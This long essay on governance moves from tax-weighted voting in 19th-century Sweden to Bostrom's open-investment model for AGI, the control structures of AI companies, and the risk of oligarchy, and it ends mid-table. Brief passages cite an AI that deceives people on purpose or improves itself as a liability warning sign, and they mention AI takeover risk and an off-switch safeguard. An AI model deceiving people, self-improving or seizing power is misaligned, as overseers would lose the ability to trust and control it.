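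Voters in rural Sweden usually made decisions themselves, at open meetings. In 1871 an average municipality had 1,540 inhabitants, and only 156 of them could vote (Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors, *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education*, 2021). An official inquiry that year found that one person or company held a majority of the votes in 54 of the country's 2,354 rural municipalities. In another 300, one voter held at least a quarter of the votes (Uppenberg and Olsson, *Under the Landlord's Thumb. Municipalities and Local Elites in Sweden 1862-1900*, 2021). By 1900 one firm, Ljusne Woxna, had 87,974 votes in its municipality, while an average Swedish taxpayer had about 50.

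The nobles, clergy, burghers and farmers in parliament had all agreed to the rule. Companies were so few and small in the 1860s that nobody foresaw how industry would change the distribution of votes. As in Prussia, landowners had accepted a formula that later shifted power away from them. Votes that did not come from farmland were the majority in 206 municipalities in 1872 and in 781 by 1909.

### When Sweden capped the votes

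Members of parliament repeatedly proposed limits after 1862. The nobility replied that the law already restrained large landowners by giving tenants the votes for the land they rented. After 1890 industrialists gained control of more municipalities, and even large landowners began to see the need for a cap.

In May 1900, Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag (1900), passed a law that barred any rural voter from casting more than a tenth of a municipality's total votes, or more than 5,000 votes. An attached sample register shows how the limit worked in an imaginary parish with 16,000 votes. A company there has 4,540 votes and a major with a large estate has 5,820, together 65% of the total. The cap cuts each of them to 1,600. But this also reduces the total to 8,840, so the company and the major still have 36% of the remaining votes.

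Uppenberg and Olsson call the cap very mild, because a government inquiry found that it affected only 42 municipalities. That number is surprisingly low, since one voter had held at least a tenth of the votes in 61% of municipalities in 1871. The inquiry may have counted only the places rich enough for the limit of 5,000 to matter.

Towns had stricter limits. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* (Sundbärg 1904), a handbook for foreign readers, reports that by then a town voter could cast at most 100 votes and at most a fiftieth of the total. Each vote also required ten times as much tax in a town as in the countryside.

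These local votes affected national laws too, because provincial councils and the councils of the largest towns chose the upper house of parliament. People with large incomes could largely control its membership, according to *The Swedish System of Proportional Representation* (Humphreys, 1911). A reform that parliament confirmed in 1909 reduced the maximum to 40 votes per person in elections to these councils. *Att styra en stad* (2002), Stockholmia's history of the city's government, reports that turnout in Stockholm rose from nearly 40% in 1910 to more than 52% in 1917, but that the political effects were limited.

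### Who paid for schools?

Lindgren and colleagues used the Swedish system to find out whether it matters which rich people have the votes. Municipalities ran the primary schools and paid for most of them through a local income tax, which they could set as they liked. Industrialists wanted educated workers, but landowners had little interest in schools because they relied on children to work on farms and on cheap adult labour that could not easily leave. Farm servants signed on for a year at a time, and until 1885 a landless person without a job could go to prison.

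The effects of votes and income are hard to separate in such a system. When industry gained votes in a municipality, the municipality was usually also getting richer, and could afford better schools whoever was in charge. Lindgren and colleagues reasoned that extra income would raise spending gradually, but that extra votes would matter most once they gave a group a majority. They followed 2,193 rural municipalities from 1881 to 1909 and looked for a change in spending when the non-farming share of votes passed 50%.

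School spending barely changed as the non-farming share of votes grew towards 50%, but rose steeply as the share grew beyond that. Spending showed no unusual change in the seven years before the balance of votes shifted, then increased over about four years.

Their headline estimate is that municipalities spent 90% to 120% more on schools when non-farming interests had all the votes than when landowners had a majority. But the equation they used seems to imply a smaller effect. It has roughly this form, where s is the non-farming share of the votes and is above one-half:

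increase in ln(school spending) = b × (s − 0.5)

The paper estimates that b is between 0.65 and 0.8 in the long run, and converts those numbers directly into percentages. But s can rise by only 0.5 after it passes the threshold, so the logarithm of spending can rise by at most 0.325 to 0.4. That is 38% to 49% more spending, which is still a large increase.

Spending started to climb at 50% of the votes and kept climbing, rather than jumping at that point as it might have if a bare majority had brought full control. Low attendance may explain this. Often fewer than ten people came to a meeting, so a group with 55% of the registered votes could easily be outvoted, while a group with 90% was fairly safe.

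Andersson and Berger (2016), in *Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden*, came to a very different conclusion about landowners. Among 1,150 rural municipalities in the early 1870s, they found that those where one voter had at least a tenth of the votes spent substantially more on primary schools. Municipalities where more people could vote tended to spend less. The result held when they used the land's suitability for farming to predict where landed elites would be.

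Both studies found that a narrow elite sometimes paid for schools that a wider group of voters would not have funded. They disagree about whether large landowners belonged to that elite. Lindgren and colleagues have the stronger design, because they followed the same municipalities over time, while Andersson and Berger compared different places at one point in time. When Lindgren and colleagues divided their municipalities by how concentrated land ownership was, the results were similar in both groups. But their data begin in 1881, and landlords might have behaved differently ten years earlier.

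Lindgren and colleagues also make the much larger claim that weighted voting played a key role in turning Sweden from one of Europe's poorest countries in the mid-nineteenth century into one of the world's richest by the 1960s. Industrialists who held a majority of the votes invested in railways as well as schools. In related research, the same economists estimate that access to a local railway raised real incomes by about 120% over 30 years.

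This evidence supports the case for railways more than the case for weighted votes. The comparison is between industrialists and landowners, under rules that gave most people no vote, so it cannot show whether farm labourers and factory workers would have voted for the same investments or better ones. More than forty years of Sweden's rise also came after the country adopted equal votes.

### Landlords who kept their tenants' votes

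Weighted voting looks much worse where landlords stayed in charge. Tenants had the votes for the land they rented, which was supposed to stop a large landowner from controlling a municipality. Uppenberg and Olsson read tenancy contracts from 13 estates in Scania, in southern Sweden, and found that 11 of them reserved some or all of those votes for the landlord. This was illegal, and the King's council said so repeatedly when people appealed. The farmhand Lars Trulsson signed a contract with such a clause in 1860, before the law changed, and another in 1878. His landlord dropped the clause only in 1888.

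The minutes of local meetings show that landlords rarely needed these clauses. In Näs, where a baron owned 95% of the land, the farmers wrote him a flattering letter asking for a new school, because the old one had an earth floor and had room for only half the children. When the municipality considered building a road, the baron's manager read out a statement that the baron did not want his tenants to take on the work, and the meeting rejected the road. The municipality later added the baron's family name, Trolle, to its own.

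In Sövestad, Count Piper told a meeting that he paid too much towards poor relief. He threatened to stop looking after his retired servants and leave them to the parish, then walked out. The meeting voted unanimously to shift the taxes as he wanted.

Uppenberg and Olsson chose five municipalities where one landlord owned more than 80% of the land, so they were not typical. In four of the five, the landlord did not have a majority of the votes. His tenants could have outvoted him, but he owned their farms, and many did not come to the meetings. The leading family had a majority only in Stora Herrestad, with 57% of the votes. Meetings there seldom had more than four people, who appointed one another to every post.

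Sundbärg's handbook concedes that the rules favoured the rich, but claims that people with very many votes often chose not to use them, and credits this to Swedish moderation. A dispute over a dog tax in the municipality of Kila suggests another explanation. The meeting counted each household equally, and the tax passed by 12 to 11. When the losers appealed, the county governor pointed out that one of the 12 had more votes than all 11 opponents together. That man lost nothing by letting the meeting count households equally, because he would have won either way.

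### How the two systems ended

Prussia's parliament repeatedly rejected suffrage reform until 1918, as Becker and Hornung note in a summary on VoxEU, an economics website. The three-class franchise ended when revolution overthrew the German monarchy in November 1918.

In Sweden, pressure for reform had been growing for decades. Bengtsson describes crowded public meetings where people without a vote discussed politics, and an alliance between the middle and working classes, both of which the system shut out. In April 1918 the government introduced a bill, Kungl. Maj:t (1918), to give each local voter one vote. The bill also required a two-thirds majority for spending on anything new. Large taxpayers would have lost their extra votes, but just over a third of those voting could still have blocked a new service.

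The right-wing parties finally accepted equal votes that autumn, after the King and several business leaders had backed them. Parliament approved the change on 18 December, and men and women voted as equals in the local elections of spring 1919. According to the Riksdag's *The fight for the right to vote*, an official history, refusing reform would have carried a real risk of violent upheaval. This fits the theory that elites share the vote because they fear revolution.

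After votes became equal, some municipalities still decided matters at open meetings, while others elected councils. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2014) compares the two systems from 1919 to 1938. Population partly determined which system a municipality used, so the study could compare places just above and just below a population threshold, which should have been alike in most other ways. Municipalities with open meetings spent 40% to 60% less on public welfare than those with councils.

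Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom interpret this as elite capture, meaning that rich people kept control through informal influence after losing their extra votes. A tenant in Näs, for example, might have kept quiet in front of the baron's manager. Spending figures alone cannot prove this interpretation, because poor people might also have missed meetings for lack of time. Whatever the reason, the two groups of municipalities treated their poor very differently, even though both had equal votes.

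### What carries over to an economy without workers

Swedish industrialists probably paid for schools because they wanted educated workers. Owners of AGI would have no such reason, so the study of school spending gives little support to weighted voting in an automated economy. AGI owners would be more like the Swedish landowners, who Lindgren and colleagues think spent only what the state required, although the landowners still needed workers for the harvest.

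The industrialists also had interests that did not depend on workers. Their representatives in Prussia wanted canals and lighter taxes on income from shares, and AI owners with extra votes would probably want power stations and lighter taxes on capital. Other people might then get cheaper electricity, but the government would have less money to support them.

The best part of weighted voting's record in both countries is that it moved power peacefully from an old elite to a more productive one. But this may have depended on landowners failing to foresee their loss of power. Lindgren and colleagues point out that landowners who looked ahead had a strong incentive to block industry, because a smaller share of local income also meant a smaller share of the votes. An AI company with a majority of the votes would have the same incentive to keep out competitors, and would be better able to recognise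 it.

A cap on votes would limit owners' power only if it applied to all their companies combined. Suppose one company paid 60% of all taxes and had 60% of the votes. The Swedish rule of 1900 would cut its votes to a tenth of the original total, or 20% of the votes that remained. But the rule applied to each taxpayer separately, so if the owners split the business into ten companies that each paid 6% of the taxes, every company would be under the limit and together they would still have 60% of the votes.

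One person, one vote would not be enough to protect people who depended on the owners for their income. Most of the tenants in Uppenberg and Olsson's five municipalities had enough votes to defeat their landlord, but they risked losing their farms if they opposed him. People who lived on payments from an AI company might be just as reluctant to oppose it if it could stop the payments. A secret ballot would make it harder for the company to punish them for their votes, and a legal right to the money would give it less to threaten them with.

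## What is the case for letting investors govern advanced AI?

Supporters of Sweden's tax-weighted votes compared a municipality to a joint-stock company. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks real companies, with shareholders all over the world, might govern the development of AGI better than the realistic alternatives would.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies would build AGI, investors from any country could buy shares in them, and the government of the country where a company was based would set safety rules. Bostrom presents the model as a purer form of the status quo, since companies already develop AI in roughly this way. He isn't strongly committed to it, but wants people to be able to compare it with more radical plans, such as a national project like the Manhattan Project.

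### Shares, votes and safety rules

Bostrom's main example is a single American company. Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments could buy its shares, including those from rival powers. He suggests a possible limit of 20% for any one foreign country, but proposes no limit for Americans.

The company could have several classes of shares, which would all earn profits but carry different numbers of votes:

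| Class | Votes per share | Possible owners |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI |
| C | 1,000 | Citizens of the same countries, or founders and other key parties |

The numbers are only illustrations, and Bostrom would ideally like a wide range of people to have both profits and votes. But share classes like these can separate profits from votes almost completely. In a company with only Class A and Class C shares, the Class C holders would have half the votes if they owned one share in every 1,001. A 20% limit on the shares a country can own would therefore do little to limit its power unless it also applied to votes.

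The government could ban products it thought unsafe, or stop work on more advanced models until the company met certain standards. Bostrom sees this as a double veto, because both the company and the government would have to approve a risky step, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's approval.

He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. A single company could pause to make its AI safer without losing a race, and the government could help it stay ahead by denying advanced chips to its competitors. Several companies would each have less power, but if one refused to sell something harmful, another might sell it.

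### Why rely on property rights?

Bostrom gives three reasons for preferring investors to a new public institution. One is that property law is old and well tested, while governments often break promises to each other. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to work together on atomic energy and to continue after the war. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, after the bomb had worked. Even a ratified treaty gives other countries no remedy in American courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law.

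The American constitution protects private property more firmly. The government must follow due process and pay fair compensation for anything it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue. There have been exceptions, such as the losses of Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War, but Bostrom thinks such exceptions are rare enough to support his case.

The US Constitution protects investors' money much better than their votes as shareholders. It lets the government take property if it pays for it, so the United States could buy out every foreign shareholder just before AGI arrived, leaving them with cash but no say in what happened next.

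Bostrom suggests further safeguards, including data centres abroad and a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the company's American data centres would run only while at least four of those countries kept sending a signal. If the United States seized the company, six or more of the countries could shut those data centres down by stopping their signals.

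The model would also give powerful people a stake in the company's survival. Politicians, rich families and foreign governments that owned shares would lose money if someone seized or sabotaged the company. Defence contractors win political support partly by spreading factories across many districts. An AI company would employ few people and might be blamed for mass unemployment, so it would need another source of support. Rival countries might also race a little less hard if they could share in the profits, though Bostrom doesn't expect them to give up their own projects.

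But shareholders who resist expropriation will probably resist taxes too. In the full version of the model, the government promises not to impose special punitive taxes on the company. People without shares would then have to seek support from a company that had deliberately recruited its owners from the most powerful people in every country.

The last reason is speed. The companies, their investors and the laws that govern them already exist. An international agency would need huge sums from governments and might take years to set up, and AGI could arrive first.

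### The fairness calculation

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. He compares the two by their Gini coefficients, where a higher number means more inequality. He starts from a published estimate of 0.89 for global wealth. Nobody has measured share ownership as carefully, but it is more concentrated. The top 1% of Americans own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of wealth. He therefore guesses that the coefficient for global share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92.

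He then imagines a project that belongs equally to all Americans and to nobody else. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so the other 95.8% would own none of it, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. On this measure, the national project would be more unequal than open investment.

One formula covers both cases. If a proportion q of the world's people own any part of a project, and g is the Gini coefficient among those owners, the coefficient for the whole world is

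G = 1 − q(1 − g)

For the national project, q is 0.042 and g is 0, so G is 0.958. If everyone alive had an equal vote, q would be 1 and G would be 0.

The result depends heavily on Bostrom's guess about how unequally shares are owned. Federal Reserve figures imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.83 for share ownership among American households. If half the world's people owned shares, and ownership among them was as unequal as it is among American households, the world coefficient would be about 0.91, in line with his guess. If only a quarter owned shares, it would be about 0.96, and open investment would have no advantage.

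The same method can score other arrangements:

| Who would have the votes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive, equally | 0 |
| Chinese citizens, equally | 0.83 |
| American and EU citizens, equally | 0.90 |
| The world's shareholders, one vote per share | 0.90–0.92 |
| The same shareholders, after seven people take 50.1% of the votes | 0.95–0.96 |
| American citizens, equally | 0.96 |

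China scores well only because it has about 17% of the world's people and the calculation assumes that they would share control equally. Few people would expect a Chinese state project to share control that way. Bostrom admits that his assumption about Americans is optimistic too. Even as vice-president, Harry Truman did not know about the atomic bomb project until Roosevelt died.

The row with seven people is based on Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), each ordinary share has one vote, but the chief executive and six other people hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. An arrangement like this removes nearly all of open investment's advantage in the calculation. The coefficient measures only voting weight, but if the seven agreed, they would have all the voting power on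 any question that a simple majority decides.

Even without special shares, a small group could control the company. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger proportion of its shares, so about 1% of the world's population could hold a majority of the company's shares. A majority of Americans is 2.1% of the world's population, so the national project is slightly more inclusive by this measure. The World Inequality Lab's lower estimate, that the richest 1% own 37% of wealth, would bring the two percentages closer.

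Bostrom expects open investment to look even better once governments around the world tax its profits and spend the money on their citizens, though this would spread only the income and not the control. Money might even stop mattering much. He imagines an investor with 1,000 galaxies who gives away a thousandth of them, enough for ten solar systems per person. Nobody could be as generous with votes, because a larger share for one person always means a smaller share for others.

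### Fair compared with what?

Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks what influence they would have otherwise. Most could not vote in an American national project, or buy shares in a company that stayed private. A United Nations project might be fairer in theory, but the governments and companies that now have power would have little reason to hand it over, and secrets would be hard to keep with staff from nearly 200 countries.

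He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them and let those people decide how to vote. The obstacle is the price. Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026) cites a press estimate that the company is worth roughly $1.5 trillion, so 1% of it would cost about $15 billion, more than Liberia produces in a year.

Many shareholders hold their shares through funds, which usually cast the votes. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies. Bostrom's comparison of these managers to elected representatives is weak, because citizens choose representatives with equal votes, while a fund customer's influence depends on how much they invest, and customers mostly choose a fund for its costs and returns.

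There are other alternatives besides a national project and the United Nations. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from a research organisation, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, an international body that built a satellite network. Intelsat's members voted roughly in proportion to what they invested. In the AGI version, the ownership would be:

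- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other founding countries, which might include Britain, Japan and the Netherlands
- 10% for countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, half of it in equal parts and half by population
- 23% for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote

Under Forethought's proposal, poor countries would get a share without buying it. India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get around 0.9%. But the United States could win ordinary votes alone, and would need other founders only for major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it. Forethought offers these numbers as a first guess.

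Bostrom thinks that such a project might seem more legitimate than a company, and that other countries might like to avoid American taxes on their profits. He objects that it would be slower to set up, would need public money, and would have no private investors to defend it if the United States tried to take it over. Of the two plans, only Forethought's allocates some ownership by population.

### Should early investors get the rewards?

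In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the model would legitimise enormous wealth or influence for the founders and early investors of AGI companies, who in his view had made human extinction more likely. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, because he didn't want to add to the danger or seem to endorse the company. Its value has since risen about 1,500-fold. A system that gives votes to investors would exclude people who refused to invest for such reasons and give a great deal of say to those who were less worried.

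Dai also recalled that investors like him would have had no votes even if they had paid, because a manager would have held their pooled shares and voted on their behalf.

Bostrom replied that the economy doesn't generally pay people according to how much they endanger or protect humanity. He favors a presumption against confiscating the gains of people who followed the existing rules, and thinks blame may be a better response. Governments could still tax the gains heavily, as long as the rate stayed well below 100%. One of his examples is an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion. Someone who gained $1.2 trillion would pay $20 billion more, which is less than 2% of their total gain.

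A tax partly addresses complaints about wealth but does much less about power. A founder who paid it in cash and kept all their Class C shares would have as many votes as before.

Another reader suggested making companies liable for the risks they take, and quoted a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. The damages a company owes would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed extra amount, and F is a number greater than 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as an AI that deceived people on purpose or improved itself. If F is 2 and three signs were present, the company pays eight times as much as it would with none. This would reduce the reward for recklessness in advance, so it avoids Bostrom's objection to punishing people retroactively. But it could only make companies pay for disasters that left someone alive to sue.

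Other readers feared that the people who run a company might use its AI for themselves, at the expense of the public and even other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, and that critics would have to show that companies are worse. He suspects that depends on which people would be in charge.

### Could a temporary arrangement last?

Bostrom intends the model to be used until superintelligence arrives. After that, he expects people to need new ways of governing, and he hopes very capable AI advisers will help design them.

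In the discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one critic argued that a company that had become the most valuable in history could block any reform that threatened its owners. Bostrom's safeguards would make this more likely, because they are meant to stop governments from taking control. The overseas data centres, powerful shareholders and public promises to respect property would still be there when the time came to replace the system. His model also has no end date. Forethought's draft treaty requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, although governments could miss that deadline.

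Shareholders might also have little influence while AGI was arriving. Bostrom points out that AI could advance too quickly for lawmakers to keep up, which would leave many decisions to a few executives. An annual shareholders' meeting would also be too slow. A broad base of shareholders could help choose those executives but could not guide them from week to week.

Some critics would rather nobody built AGI until it was safe. Bostrom says that his paper doesn't address whether to build it, and that every governance model faces the danger of an AI seizing power. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed, because an international agreement to halt development would prevent anyone from building such an AI. Open investment could make that agreement harder to reach, since a halt would cost the world's most influential shareholders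 a great deal of money.

### What has changed since 2025?

Bostrom's paper has changed little since he published it in July 2025. The August revision kept the same share classes and fairness calculation, and added notes on public investment funds and on "golden shares", which give a government a veto. The copy on LessWrong was still the August version in May 2026.

Anthropic's share sale is the closest thing so far to a test. Bostrom had predicted that AI companies would begin to run out of private investors once they needed hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The sale and a private placement alongside it raised about $117 billion, including about $10 billion from Google, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Many more people can now own part of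 a leading AI company, as Bostrom had hoped.

People who buy the shares cannot control Anthropic. Vonk sums up the offer as "you can buy a share, not a say". The initial 980 million shares, at $83 each, were only about 5% of the company at the valuation reported in the press. The sale fits Bostrom's second reason because it gives more people and companies a financial interest in Anthropic's survival, but it does little to spread votes.

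The American government's promises have become harder to judge. One reader told Bostrom that President Trump had made it impossible for the United States to guarantee anything. Bostrom replied that foreign investors still wanted American assets and that the interest rate on long-term government debt was not especially high. This is evidence that investors expect to get their money back, but not that a government would let foreigners help control a technology with military uses.

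In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a reported proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to American public funds. A voluntary gift would fit Bostrom's model and give the government a reason to protect the companies. It would also weaken the model's double veto, because strict safety rules would then reduce the value of the government's own shares. If the government demanded the shares without paying, that would be the kind of expropriation the model is supposed to prevent.

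Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. The R Street Institute, a think-tank that favours free markets, opposes government ownership and control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Bostrom objects that nationalisation would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. Altman's reported plan would also give them nothing, because the shares would go to American funds.

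## How could control by owners turn into oligarchy?

American public funds could own 5% of every leading AI company and still have almost no say in what those companies build, because small groups already control most of them. Oligarchy is lasting rule by a small group that can protect its position against everyone else, and these groups do not yet have that power. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders combined, but he has to obey laws he didn't write, and voters can elect politicians who want stricter ones. Owners would become oligarchs if they could use their control of companies to gain lasting control of the laws.

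### Who controls the leading AI companies

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has three classes of shares, with ten votes, one vote and no votes per share. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held just over half of the votes while owning roughly a tenth of the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull, a trading platform.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in 2026. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX expected him to have about 82.4% after a sale at $135 a share, according to its *S-1/A*, an amended filing for investors.

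Ten-vote shares make control cheap. Suppose one person owns all the ten-vote shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each. If that person owns a fraction e of the company, their fraction of the votes is

v = 10e / (1 + 9e)

An owner whose shares carry ten votes each, when everyone else's carry one, needs only one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9%, to hold half of the votes. Zuckerberg would need about 13% of Meta's shares for his 60% of the votes, and Musk about 32% of SpaceX's for his 82.4%. They would need more if other people also held ten-vote shares.

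OpenAI and Anthropic separate votes from ownership more completely. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI's business and Microsoft owns 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, 2026, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*). The foundation's power comes from a special share. It could sell its whole stake and still control the board, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a commentary by two of the restructuring's critics.

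A special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the general votes but lets them elect only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four through another special share. Neither share earns profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but Zinner reports that neither can vote on general matters.

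According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Those shares come to roughly 10% of the company for all seven founders combined.

| Company | Who has control | Instrument | Voting control | Share of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Ten-vote shares | Just over 50% | Roughly 10% |
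| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Ten-vote shares | About 60% | At least 13% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | Ten-vote shares | About 82% | At least 32% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Special share | Appoints every director | 26% |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Special share | Elects four of seven directors | None |
| Anthropic | Seven founders | Special share | 50.1% of general votes, electing three directors | Roughly 10% |

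Shares with unequal votes have become much more common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Investors have not obviously suffered. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have lagged by 2.4 points. But founders of promising companies may find it easier to insist on extra votes, so their control need not be the reason for the higher returns.

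### Do the foundation and the trust restrain investors?

On paper, both structures protect the companies well against ordinary shareholders. Microsoft cannot replace OpenAI's directors, and Amazon cannot vote out Anthropic's, even if a faster release would earn either investor far more. Both AI companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

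OpenAI accepted further limits in an agreement with California's attorney general. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough.

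The people with these powers might not use them. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict of interest by keeping the safety committee's chair off the business's board.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's trustees choose directors but have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors. The founders helped choose the original trustees, which might help preserve the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of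 those individuals".

A vacancy can change who controls a company. In early October 2026, before the share sale, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. A vote could then have tied at three to three, and the chief executive would have broken the tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). loops also notes that the trust's agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how shareholders might dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

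It is also unclear who would hold the trustees to their purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) reports that, according to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and some large, long-term shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might sue trustees who harmed the company, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow something dangerous but profitable.

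### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call it "amoral drift" when a company gradually loses its social aims under market pressure. Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder who would pollute offers a high price for its shares. A shareholder with one vote in a million has almost no effect on the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it and sell, even if they would rather the company stayed clean. Directors who fear such a bid may start polluting first, to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

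Hart and Zingales's remedies take power away from shareholders, for example by giving a founder extra votes or putting a foundation in charge of the board. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protected them against shareholders when they needed protection from employees and suppliers. AI companies pay both groups partly in shares, so the people they most depend on also stand to profit from risk-taking. These groups have more leverage than ordinary shareholders, who can only vote or sell, because researchers can resign and cloud providers can cut off the computers.

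The main evidence comes from OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had no shareholders to answer to. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers, Microsoft promised jobs to all of them, and Altman was back within days. Most of the directors who had fired him left. Employees had a lot of money at stake. In February 2024 they could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

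The law review says it can only speculate about what drove these events. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence that people put profit ahead of safety. Many employees may simply have wanted Altman back. The episode is much stronger evidence that a board's legal powers can fail when the people who do the work reject its decision.

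OpenAI has since restructured and Anthropic has gone public, but Anthropic's new investors fit the argument closely. Seven companies bought $26 billion of its shares in the private sale, and Zinner found that five of them already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. One of the five, Broadcom, also offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for equipment. These investors have no general votes, but their contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

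The law review suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. However, somebody would have to measure safety, and a bonus paid after three years cannot be withheld for a mistake that takes ten years to appear. Companies could also sell bonds that they don't have to repay if they meet their social goals, and use the money to pay suppliers in cash instead of shares, but too few investors may be willing to buy such bonds.

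None of these remedies would give the public more power. The foundation and the trust limit investors' power by moving votes from many shareholders to a few founders, trustees and foundation directors, whom the public does not choose either. These few may well use their power more responsibly than investors would, but if they did not, it would be very hard for anyone else to remove them.

When OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible share sale in June 2026, Altman argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). Under OpenAI's current structure, people who bought the shares would still have little say over the board.

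### From votes in a company to power over a country

The path from this kind of control to oligarchy has several steps:

1. A few people hold most of the votes where important decisions take place.
2. They choose rules that favour people in their position.
3. Their wealth then grows faster than everyone else's.
4. The extra wealth brings them more votes, or more informal influence if votes are equal.
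5. AI replaces the staff, officials and soldiers who could have refused their orders.

People who control companies can already use their power to keep it. At SpaceX, owners of ten-vote shares can elect 51% of the directors as long as a single such share exists, even if they no longer have most of the votes. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to this in a letter to the company (CII, 2026). Shareholders also have to take their complaints to private arbitration and cannot sue in federal court (Fortune, 2026). Musk does not need a board with a majority of independent directors.

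People who bought SpaceX shares could have invested elsewhere, but citizens cannot opt out of a national law so easily. If votes followed wealth, AI owners could exempt their profits from tax or create a licence that only existing companies could obtain.

Under one person, one vote, people who get richer gain no extra votes, but they may still gain informal influence. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes a G7 summit in June 2026 at which Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump. Attending a summit is not the same as controlling policy, and nobody knows what the leaders would have done without these guests, but ordinary voters do not have this kind of access.

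### A bloc that starts with 30% of the capital

Suppose a group of owners has 30% of a country's capital and makes up 1% of its people. The group's capital grows by 10% a year, while everyone else's grows by 5%. After t years, the group's share is

s = 0.3 × 1.10ᵗ / (0.3 × 1.10ᵗ + 0.7 × 1.05ᵗ)

| Year | Votes if they follow capital | Votes under one person, one vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 1% |
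| 5 | 35.1% | 1% |
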